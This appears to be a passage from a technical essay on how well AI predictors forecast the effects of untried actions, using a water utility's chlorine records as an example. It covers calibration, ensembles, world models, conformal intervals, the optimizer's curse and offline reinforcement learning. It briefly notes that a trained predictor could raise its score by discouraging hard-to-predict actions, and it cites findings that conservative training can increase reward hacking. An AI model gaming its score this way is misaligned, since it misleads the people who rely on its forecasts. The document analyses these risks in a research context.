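Most of these studies use results that the models have not seen. This stops the models from recalling the answers, but the interventions may still be familiar. Suppose the utility asks a model what share of samples will fail next month with chlorine at 2.0 mg/L. No training data could contain next month's results, so the question passes the strictest test for leaks. It is still easy, because 6% of 4,000 batches at that dose have already failed. For the compound, the result is unseen and the action is also unsupported, meaning that no record pairs it with an outcome.

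A cutoff date therefore tests only the weaker condition. The 16 private tasks in *Science Prediction Universe* illustrate the difference. Some involve standard reactions with different bases and solvents, others involve the same lithium salt dissolved in different solvents, and the rest involve variants of known antibodies or antibody fragments, many of which differ from a reference by a single amino acid. Nobody had published these results, but chemists and biologists have published many similar ones.

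The economic trials are harder to classify as tests of untried actions. Their programs were new in that no results were public, but researchers usually propose a trial because earlier work suggests that the program will help, and few of the effects in Vivalt's sample were harmful. A registered plan can also contain results from a pilot, in which case someone has already tried the program. Vivalt asks why researchers should run trials whose results a model can forecast so well, and whether they should run more ambitious ones, which would also be a harder test of the models.

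*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that familiarity matters. They fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On entirely new studies, the predicted answers matched the real ones 36% better than before fine-tuning. When the training data included other conditions of the same study, the improvement was 71%. These figures concern the distribution of answers, so Li and Ji's warning applies to them, but they suggest that training on closely related data helps a lot. Batistoni and colleagues similarly attribute the accuracy of fine-tuned models in general to "families of closely related studies".

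The table puts the main results in rough order, starting with the interventions closest to known ones.

| What is new in the test | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new condition in a study from the training data | Kolluri and colleagues | Match with real answers improved by 71% |
| Variants of known molecules, and new conditions for known reactions | Tu and colleagues (private tasks) | 12 of 13 configurations beat chance |
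| New messages in American surveys | Ashokkumar and colleagues | Strong correlation, but effects about twice too large |
| New economic programs, mostly in randomized trials | Vivalt | Squared error 47% below a forecast of no effect |
| Payments and messages to promote vaccination, in new populations | Batistoni and colleagues | Erratic without a pilot, and no clear advantage over "no effect" with one |
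| An action with no close relative in the records | No test | Unknown |

Accuracy does not fall steadily down this list. The studies used different models and measures. Paying people to get vaccinated is a familiar idea, but the vaccination trials may have been hard to predict because of their populations and their focus on behavior. The order of the list could also change with how the experiments are described, just as the compound counted as new or familiar depending on whether the log recorded its name or called it a disinfectant.

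Only the last row matters for the compound, and an average over the other rows can't supply its value. Suppose a benchmark has 95 questions about familiar interventions, with a typical error of 0.05, and 5 about unfamiliar ones, with an error of 0.5. The average error is 0.07 and the median is 0.05, and neither shows that errors on unfamiliar interventions are ten times as large. Researchers could show this difference by rating each intervention by its distance from the nearest earlier one and reporting accuracy at each distance. Even then, the results would stop at the most unusual intervention anyone had tried, so applying them to the compound would still require extrapolation.

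### Forecasts that never get a score

Someone could start to fill the last row by recording forecasts about untried actions and waiting for people to take some of them. The difficulty is that people take only some. For a forecast p about action a, the score is

1(A = a) · S(p, Y)

where S measures how well p fits the outcome Y, and 1(A = a) is 1 if someone takes the action and 0 otherwise. If the utility refuses the compound, the forecast gets a zero whatever it was.

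The forecasts that get scored would also be an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the predictor assesses 100 untried compounds and the utility uses the 30 with the lowest forecasts. After a year, the utility would know whether those 30 forecasts were too optimistic, but it would have learned nothing about the other 70 compounds, some of which may have been harmless or even better.

Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes the state of AI forecasting in November 2026, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Their performance is less clear on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if one party won. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional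 questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement. A new benchmark is in preparation.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, offer little help. Alexander says organizers have been slow to try conditional questions partly because they have to refund the bets if the condition never comes true.

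Even a conditional forecast that gets scored can reflect confounding instead of the effect of an action. In Alexander's example, a bad economy leads voters to change the party in power and then continues. A forecaster would correctly say that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins, although the opposition would not have caused it. One proposed remedy is to split the forecast by many background variables, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. This method applies the adjustment formula to forecasts instead of records. It can deal with confounding, but for the compound, each of the 1,024 forecasts would concern a group of batches that nobody has treated.

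The institute tests causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. They can do this as often as they like, so they can score every forecast, including forecasts about moves no player would choose. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts should be different in the game than in the real world. That may be right for familiar decisions, but the comparison is weaker for untried actions, because the game's rules fix what a move can do, while the compound might react with something nobody has listed.

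### Why honest forecasts need every action to have a chance

The missing scores also affect what forecasters report. In a decision market, an organizer uses experts' forecasts to choose an action, and the simplest rule is to take the one they forecast will turn out best. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that under this rule an expert may earn more by lying, whichever scoring rule the organizer uses.

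Suppose the market's current estimates are that 20% of samples will fail with chlorine and 4% with the compound, but an expert knows the true figures are 6% and 3%. The market pays for improving an estimate. With a squared-error score, the expected payment for correcting an estimate q to the true value p is (q − p)².

- If the expert reports both figures honestly, the utility uses the compound and the expert expects (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001.
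- If the expert claims that 10% will fail with the compound, the utility uses chlorine and the expert expects (0.20 − 0.06)² = 0.0196.

The lie pays 196 times as much, and nobody will discover it, because no batch gets the compound.

Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder worked out the remedy in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The organizer chooses at random, giving each action k a probability φₖ above zero, and divides the payment by the probability of the action it took. The expected payment is then

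Σₖ φₖ · (improvementₖ / φₖ) = Σₖ improvementₖ

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by steering the choice. In the example, an honest expert now earns 0.0196 + 0.0001 = 0.0197. Giving the false figure for the compound makes that estimate worse by 0.0048 on average, which lowers the total to 0.0148. The method works like inverse propensity weighting and also requires φ to be nonzero for every action. If φ is zero for some action, the division is undefined and the payment doesn't depend on what the expert said about that action.

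The probabilities can be tiny, and experts don't need to know them as long as they trust that none is zero. But small probabilities require large payments. If the utility has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the compound, it has to multiply the payment by 1,000 when it does choose the compound. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* notes that this makes rewards highly variable and exposes the organizer to large worst-case losses.

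Training could give an AI predictor the same incentive, even though it earns no money. If its forecasts help decide which actions go ahead, and training scores it only on those actions, it can raise its score by discouraging actions whose outcomes are hard to predict.

The proxy paper proposes a way to avoid the random choice. The organizer asks for forecasts of a substitute quantity and picks the action with the best forecast. If the organizer will observe the substitute whatever it decides, it can score every forecast. The utility could ask what share of bacteria will survive in a beaker of river water treated with the compound, and run that test even if it then refuses the compound. The predictor would build up a record on untried chemicals without anyone drinking them. But that record would only cover beakers, so the utility would still have to assume that a chemical that works in a beaker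 also works in miles of old pipe.

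## Warnings drawn from the predictor's own uncertainty

Nobody can check a forecast about the compound until someone uses the compound. An approver who has to decide before then could ask for a measure of the predictor's uncertainty. Such measures try to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with the right data. Ordinary randomness remains even with plenty of data. After 4,000 records, the utility can be fairly sure that about 6% of tomorrow's batches will fail at 2.0 mg/L of chlorine, but it can't tell which ones.

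### Disagreement among several models

A common measure uses an ensemble, a group of models trained to do the same job. The analyst trains several models on the same records but varies something incidental, such as their random starting values. The analyst then gives every model the same action and measures how far apart the forecasts are, for example by their standard deviation:

disagreement = √[ (1/M) · Σᵢ (fᵢ(a) − f̄(a))² ]

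Here M is the number of models, fᵢ(a) is model i's forecast for action a, and f̄(a) is the average forecast.

The four curves fitted earlier to the utility's chlorine records can serve as a small ensemble. At 2.0 mg/L they all give about 6%, so the disagreement is close to zero. At 3.0 mg/L they give 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. At 6.0 mg/L they range from −2% to 64%, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

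The models' forecasts differ little near the data because training moves every model toward the same recorded averages. Where there are no records, each forecast depends on its model's form and starting values, which may differ between models.

They may also be the same. The four curves disagree because they have different shapes, but most ensembles consist of copies of one architecture trained on the same data. Suppose the utility trains five regression trees, each on a random resample of its records. Each tree predicts the average of its highest-dose group, so at 2.0 mg/L the forecasts differ by about 0.4 points because of sampling. They differ by exactly as much at 3.0 mg/L and at 60. If chlorine corrodes the pipes above 2.5 mg/L and 60% of samples fail, the five trees will still agree on about 6%. (A Gaussian process's variance at least grows with distance by construction.)

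Mixing architectures doesn't help with the compound if all the models have the same inputs. If those inputs are only chlorine dose and ultraviolet light, every model receives the same values for the compound as for untreated water, so their predictions will agree at about 10%.

When two models forecast different failure rates for the same action, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement does not show that they are right, because both may be wrong for the same reason.

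### Simulated futures that drift back to familiar states

Many predictors forecast one step at a time, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement still gives a warning over many such steps. They studied the world model in Dreamer, a widely used design for agents that learn from camera images. The model compresses the agent's past observations into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It can repeat this prediction for many steps without another image.

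The researchers used four simulated control tasks, which were swinging a pole upright on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained two versions of the world model five times on each task, each time with an ensemble of five networks that learned to predict the next latent state. They picked ten starting states on which the five networks agreed closely and ten on which they disagreed most, and ran the world model forward 50 steps from each state ten times. To find the true error, they gave the same actions to the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

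From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from the familiar starts, while the error in body positions kept growing. From the familiar starts, disagreement stayed low throughout, although the error grew too. When the model received new images along the way, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate.

Berger and colleagues explain this by an "attractor" effect. The model's predictions drift toward states that were common in training, even though the simulated body is in a different state. The five networks agree on these common states because they have plenty of data there. For comparison, the researchers plotted a model that works directly with body positions instead of images. Its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable, which at least makes the problem visible. The evidence for the attractor comes from plots of the best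 training run on each task, which the researchers describe as observations and not as definitive findings.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because the unfamiliar starts were chosen for their extreme disagreement, and almost any path from such a state leads to more ordinary ones. But this can't explain the results from the familiar starts, where disagreement never rose as the error grew.

The model also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. This is probably because a trained agent spends much of its time in states where it does well, so predictions that drift toward familiar states also drift toward good results. An approver would then see an overly favorable forecast with a low uncertainty score.

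Suppose the utility's predictor simulates the compound hour by hour as the water moves through the pipes. In the first hour, the simulated water is unlike anything in the log, and the ensemble's predictions differ widely. By the third hour, it resembles ordinary chlorinated water, and all the models predict that it is safe. The only useful warning came in the first hour, and averaging over the whole day would obscure it. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and that these models may have to represent states differently.

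### Measuring the evidence behind each step

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a change of this kind. Their Lucid World Model gives, for each state and action, an amount of evidence for every possible next state as well as a prediction. If S is the total evidence, the "doubt" about that step is

u = W / (W + S)

where W is a fixed number, usually 2. With evidence worth eight observations, the doubt is 0.2. With none, it is 1. The prediction then blends the evidence with a uniform guess over the K possible next states:

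prediction = (1 − u) · (each state's share of the evidence) + u / K

Dreamer's standard model also mixes in a uniform guess, but always with a weight of 1%. Wen and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming 198 observations for every combination of state and action, including those that never occurred.

The researchers also prove that a prediction alone doesn't determine how much evidence supports it. For example, a forecast that gives three outcomes probabilities of about 67%, 27% and 7% could rest on 8, 18 or 198 observations. All three versions fit the data equally well, so ordinary training can't distinguish them. They therefore add a penalty that pulls the estimated evidence toward zero. Recorded transitions counteract the penalty where they exist, and elsewhere the estimate should fall.

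To deal with drift, the model multiplies the trust in successive steps, where the trust τ in a step is roughly 1 − u:

trust after n steps = τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τₙ

If the compound's first simulated hour has a doubt of 0.6 and every later hour has the minimum, trust falls to about 0.4 in the first hour and stays there, because later hours cannot restore it even when they look familiar.

Wen and colleagues built this into four existing world models and compared it with 17 other uncertainty measures, using 11 of them in each of two main tests. In one test, they trained agents in a maze and then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. The table shows how often each measure gives a higher uncertainty for a random view of the new room than for a random familiar view, where guessing would score 0.5.

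| World model | Doubt | Spread of the prediction (entropy) | Disagreement in an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Scores below 0.5 mean the measure rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. The model's predictions were sharp there because the room's walls looked like those in its training data.

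In the other main test, the researchers replaced the actions in simulated futures with random ones. The measure of doubt rose in every case, by anywhere from only 15% to more than fivefold, while many of the other measures hardly changed. In a separate test, an alarm based on doubt went off before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot, while one based on entropy missed all 20.

Other results are more mixed. Across three control tasks, discarding the fifth of simulated steps with the least trust reduced the error no more than discarding the steps furthest ahead. Among steps equally far ahead, the less trusted ones did have worse predictions, and removing them cut the error by up to 23%. In a navigation example, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. Its doubt was high because the walls of a dead end had new paint, although they had not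 moved. The same rule would have turned the agent away from its goal if the goal had been past the newly painted walls, because doubt measures unfamiliarity, which may or may not be dangerous.

The researchers prove that, in an idealized model with a separate entry for every pairing of state and action, an untried pairing gets a doubt of exactly 1, no matter how common the state and the action are separately. This is the warning the utility would want for chlorine with ultraviolet light. But the proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which share what they learn across pairings, and the evidence for real models comes from mazes, games and simulated robots. The idealized model's doubt, like the propensity, would be the same for all three of the planner's proposals.

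### What language models report about their own confidence

A language model can report how confident it is in an answer. Its confidence is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%, and likewise for other values. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

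The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest on hard questions. One task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, given the person's sex and a minimum age. The models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest questions they were underconfident. Confidence therefore changed less than accuracy did as questions got harder, which is a problem for judging untried actions because they are likely to be among the hardest cases. Across the whole lifespan task, models trained to reason before answering had an average gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others. This is encouraging, but official life tables exist for that task and there is no such table for the compound.

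*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence in forecasts of real experiments. Its 405 questions come from physics, biology and chemistry studies published after March 31, 2025. Models and human experts predicted the results and rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was to predict without running the experiment. They also rated their confidence and each question's difficulty.

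The experts were right about 20% of the time overall, and the models 14% to 26% of the time. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Given their low overall accuracy, the experts can have rated at most about a quarter of the questions very feasible, but an approver could have relied on their predictions for those questions.

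The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts rated as feasible. So the questions did differ in how predictable they were for a model, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this. A utility could therefore ask a chemist how predictable the compound's effect is, even if a language model makes the forecast. The models' stated confidence also hardly changed when the researchers supplied relevant background facts, although their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

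The 15 models in this test are now old, and they had no web access. They were OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro; two of Meta's Llama models; two of Alibaba's Qwen models; and DeepSeek v3. Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard listed the same 15 in April 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 25.3%.

Newer models forecast some experiments much better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five current models predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). But accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81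 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a user would need to know whether a new task was one the model could forecast well. The study did not measure the models' confidence in their forecasts.

The paper by Bansal and colleagues contains some indirect evidence about hedging. It reports that all the models underestimated large changes. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of 1 unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61. However, an unsure forecaster ought to predict smaller changes than those that occur. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how much actual change went with each unit of predicted change. The two published figures give an average of about 0.8 (0.49/0.61), so the changes Opus 5.5 predicted were slightly too large.

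Asking for a range instead of a rating has also worked poorly. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents developing algorithms wrote down a range for each score before running the code. Depending on the set-up, the real score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most of the scores outside it were worse than predicted. The ranges did not become more reliable during a run, even though the agents had a history of their earlier predictions.

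### Why confidence can work near the training data

In one recent system, confidence did track accuracy. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and scores. They trained it on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 tasks, together with the programs' real output. On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training.

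The model first predicts which of 82 outcomes will occur, such as a clean run or a particular type of error. The system uses the probability of the most likely outcome as the model's confidence, rather than asking the model to rate itself. When Ko and colleagues sorted the new programs into five groups by confidence, accuracy rose from group to group. They then let an agent rely on confident predictions and run the program for real when confidence was low. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, with broadly similar results. In a separate comparison, it used 19% less running time than skipping runs at random, so the confidence scores helped identify which runs to skip.

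Ko and colleagues' results most likely differ from Sehwag and colleagues' because their test programs were closer to the training data. The new programs were not copies of old ones, but the model was trained on about 29,000 other programs per task. The *SciPredict* questions each came from a recent study on a different subject. On three tasks left out of training, Ko and colleagues' model matched the real output only 53.3% of the time. Their evidence that accuracy rises with confidence comes from the 17 tasks used in training.

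But the two studies also differ in how they measured confidence. Ko and colleagues used a probability from inside the model, while Sehwag and colleagues used a stated rating. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that large models can be reasonably calibrated on factual questions when researchers read such internal probabilities. Ko and colleagues also trained their model on the outcomes it had to predict. We can't attribute the difference in results entirely to distance until someone compares the same kind of confidence on near and distant cases.

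There is still a general reason to expect distance to matter. The 4,000 outcomes for chlorine at 2.0 mg/L correct both a model's forecasts and its confidence in them, but no outcomes exist to correct its confidence about the compound. Checking the predictor's calibration on past forecasts would not reveal the problem, because those forecasts all concern other treatments.

The utility also lacks the agent's fallback. When confidence is low, the agent can run the program and lose only some computing time. The utility's equivalent would be to use the compound, which is what it is trying to decide whether to do.

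### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces the predictor's opinion of itself with its record. Suppose the utility's predictor forecasts the share of samples that will fail each week, and the utility has 99 past weeks that it did not use for training. To get a 90% interval, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute the size of the forecast error in each of the 99 weeks.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 1.5 percentage points.
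3. Add and subtract that amount from the next forecast. A forecast of 6% becomes 4.5% to 7.5%.

In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the analyst takes the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(outcome falls in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The 90% guarantee holds for any predictor, however poor, as long as the new week comes from the same process as the old ones. The new week's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor predictor has large past errors, so its intervals are wide.

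The guarantee is an average over weeks, so if the utility tried something unusual one week in ten, the intervals could miss in all of those weeks and still be right 90% of the time overall. A week with the compound also does not come from the same process as the past weeks. If the predictor forecasts a 4% failure rate for the compound, the recipe gives an interval of 2.5% to 5.5%. In World B, where the rate is 90%, that interval would miss every time.

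Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues worked out a correction in 2019 for new cases that differ from the old ones in a known way. It gives each past error a weight, called a density ratio, equal to how common such cases will be divided by how common they were. When the mix of circumstances stays the same and only the choice of actions changes, the weight is

w(a, x) = P_new(A = a | X = x) / P_old(A = a | X = x)

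The denominator is the propensity. Suppose the utility used chlorine in half of the past weeks and ultraviolet light in the rest, and plans to use chlorine in 90% of future weeks. Errors from chlorine weeks get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and errors from ultraviolet weeks get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With these weights, the guarantee holds for the new mix.

The method also needs a weight for the new case, because its unknown error might be larger than any so far. If the utility switches entirely to the compound, every past week gets a weight of zero, since its treatment will never occur again. The compound's weight is 1/0, which is undefined. As the compound's propensity approaches zero, the unknown error gets all the weight, and the interval widens to 0% to 100%, the same as Manski's worst-case bounds.

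A few trials would not narrow the interval much. Even if circumstances didn't matter, a 90% interval would require at least nine weeks with the compound. With eight, the next error would have a one-in-nine chance of being the largest yet, which is more than the 10% that a 90% interval allows. A 99% interval would require 99 weeks.

Software can hide the problem. Analysts often estimate the density ratio with a classifier, and a classifier that never returns a probability of exactly zero will produce a finite ratio for the compound. The software may then report a narrow "90%" interval that isn't guaranteed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

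### What a usable warning would report

A warning would be more useful to an approver if it included the nearest evidence, the assumption that connects that evidence to the proposal, and the forecast with and without that assumption. Warnings for the planner's three proposals could look like this.

| Proposal | Nearest evidence | Assumption that bridges the gap | Failure rate with the assumption | Failure rate without it |
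|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at 3.0 mg/L | 4,000 batches at 2.0 mg/L, of which 6% failed | The rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per mg/L | 1% to 11% | 0% to 100% |
| Chlorine with ultraviolet light | Batches with one or the other, of which 6% and 5% failed | Light prevents the same share of failures whether or not chlorine would have prevented them | 3% | 1% if the reductions add up; 0% to 100% with no assumption |
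| New compound | 4,000 batches with the same amount of free chlorine, of which 6% failed | The compound affects the water only through free chlorine | 6% | 0% to 100% |

The last column is nearly the same in every row because no records cover any of the three actions. The rows differ in their assumptions, which the approver has to judge. Unlike a confidence score of 85%, these assumptions give experts something to check. An engineer may know whether anything in the pipes corrodes between 2.0 and 3.0 mg/L, and a chemist can test the compound's other effects in a beaker.

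High disagreement or uncertainty on the other measures is still a good reason to look more closely at a proposal. The table is worth checking even when these values are low, because five models can share the assumption in its third column.

If a language model fills in the table, its forecast may not depend on the assumption it states. The approver can check the nearest evidence against the log, then test the assumption by changing it. For example, the approver could tell the model that the rest of the compound's molecule feeds bacteria in the pipes and ask for a new forecast. If the forecast is still 6%, it did not depend on the stated assumption, and the approver still doesn't know what it was based on.

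## How search exploits prediction errors, and rules for approving untried actions

An approver can check the assumptions behind one proposal, but a plan generator may request forecasts for thousands of plans and submit only the one with the best forecast. That plan may be the best, or it may be the one whose forecast is most over-optimistic.

### Why the best forecast is too good

Suppose the utility's planner considers 200 plans, using a predictor to estimate how many percentage points each would cut from the failure rate. Half of the plans adjust familiar treatments, and each would actually lower the rate by 1 point. The other half use untried compounds that would have no effect. The predictor's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.1 points for the familiar plans and 1 point for the untried ones.

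On average, the best forecast among the familiar plans is about 1.25 points, and the best among the untried plans is about 2.5, so the planner will almost always submit an untried plan, even though the untried plans are worthless. The forecast for any one untried plan has only a 2.3% chance of being at least 2 points too high, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 forecasts is.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In one of their examples, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The excess grows to about 3.2 with 1,000 options and 3.9 with 10,000. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as roughly σ√(2 log N) for N similar options with independent errors of standard deviation σ. The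 excess therefore grows slowly with the number of options but in proportion to the size of the errors, which tend to be largest for actions that the records don't cover.

A predictor that is accurate on average can still produce this effect. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study organizations that fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model to estimate the policy's benefit. They show that the estimated benefit can be large and spurious even if the model is accurate and well calibrated, past treatments were assigned at random, and the organization evaluates the policy on a separate part of the data.

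### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward. In the offline version it learns only from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything itself, which is the position of a predictor that has only the utility's log. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training moves each estimate toward the target

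r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below one. The maximum covers every action, including those that nobody took in state s′. Suppose the best recorded action there is worth 1.0, but the network wrongly gives an unrecorded one a value of 2.5. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target is 2.25 instead of 0.9. The error then raises the value of the earlier action that led to s′, and of the actions before that.

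In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this problem extrapolation error. In one experiment, two agents trained at the same time to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same records. The first agent's actions produced the records, and the second agent, which only trained on them, did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent trained on an expert's records soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

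The first agent did better because when it overrated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result and corrected the estimate. The second agent could not do this, so Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the records. They proved that in a finite problem without randomness, a version of this method does at least as well from any recorded state as whoever collected the data.

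### When a longer search makes plans worse

World models have the same weakness. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal. In each round, a common planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and samples new ones near those. The researchers ran the plan in a simulator after every round to see whether more search helped.

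In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded in 56% of the test problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcome kept improving. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This was partly specific to the task, because the search exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. But in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that the researchers tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of such problems. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

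A novelty score that measured how far the predicted end state was from the training data identified the failing plans no better than guessing, because the search had found plans whose predicted endings looked normal. Limiting each action to the recorded range cut the losses in the two-room task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference in a task with a robot arm and a cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. The utility would have the same problem if a filter checked the chlorine dose and the lamp power separately and approved a combination of the two that had never been tried.

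Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. In the two-room task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. The check can catch a forecast that doesn't fit its own plan, but it would miss a consistent forecast based on a false premise, such as a 6% failure rate predicted on the assumption that a compound only releases chlorine when it does more than that.

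More search does help when the predictor is accurate. Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures in a task that involved pushing a block. In 17 of them, the model rated a known solution above every recorded candidate, so the search had missed it. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the model's ratings were the problem because the planner's measure of success worked well on real outcomes but was close to chance on predicted ones. The researchers then ignored the model and had the robot carry out the average of the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations. This solved 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the demonstrations.

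A stronger optimizer does not necessarily exploit errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample at random. Predicted reward exceeded actual reward by nearly the same amount for all of them, and the paper attributes this to how it estimates long-term value.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

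The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which lowers each forecast by an amount that depends on its uncertainty:

penalized forecast = forecast − k · (stated standard deviation)

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual strategy for agents that can experiment, which is to raise their estimates of uncertain actions so that they try them and learn. An agent that can't collect new data gains nothing from raising them and would choose badly.

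With k = 2, the forecast for the best untried plan in the utility's example falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and the forecast for the best familiar plan from 1.25 to 1.05, so the familiar plan ranks higher. But this result depends on how many plans the planner considers and on whether the stated uncertainty is right. The table gives the average of the best penalized forecast in each group.

| Plans in each group | Familiar | Untried, with the correct uncertainty of 1 | Untried, with a wrongly stated uncertainty of 0.1 |
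|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | −0.46 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 1.85 | 3.65 |

With 1,000 plans in each group, some forecasts are more than three standard deviations too high, so a worthless plan wins even though every stated uncertainty is correct. A penalty large enough for a small search may therefore be too small for a larger one.

If the predictor wrongly assigns an uncertainty of 0.1 to the untried plans, the penalty fails from the start. It would fail even if only ten of the 100 untried plans had this error, because the best of those ten would average 1.34 after the penalty, which beats 1.05. Search thus selects for errors in the uncertainty estimates as well as in the forecasts. Uncertainty estimates are often wrong for untried actions, for example when all the models in an ensemble share a false assumption. *Regularized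 Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make methods of this type perform worse.

Pessimism works when the estimates are reasonable. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) tested a penalty of 0.75 standard deviations on a problem where the data covered one action poorly. With the smallest sample, the penalty reduced how often the learned policy chose that action from 49% to 23%. With the largest, the policy rarely chose it with or without the penalty. However, that action appeared in the data, so a larger sample could correct its estimate, which is impossible for an action with no records. Caution at one stage may also not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking (scoring well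 without doing what the score is meant to measure) when a model goes on to learn online.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment instead, which moves each forecast toward the effect expected beforehand. Suppose the true effects of untried compounds average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 1 then gets a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or 20%, so the forecast of 2.5 shrinks to 0.5. If the prior is right, this removes the excess however many plans the planner considers. The utility has tested no compounds, so it can't estimate the prior from its own results, as a company that had tested hundreds could.

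### Refusing on the worst case

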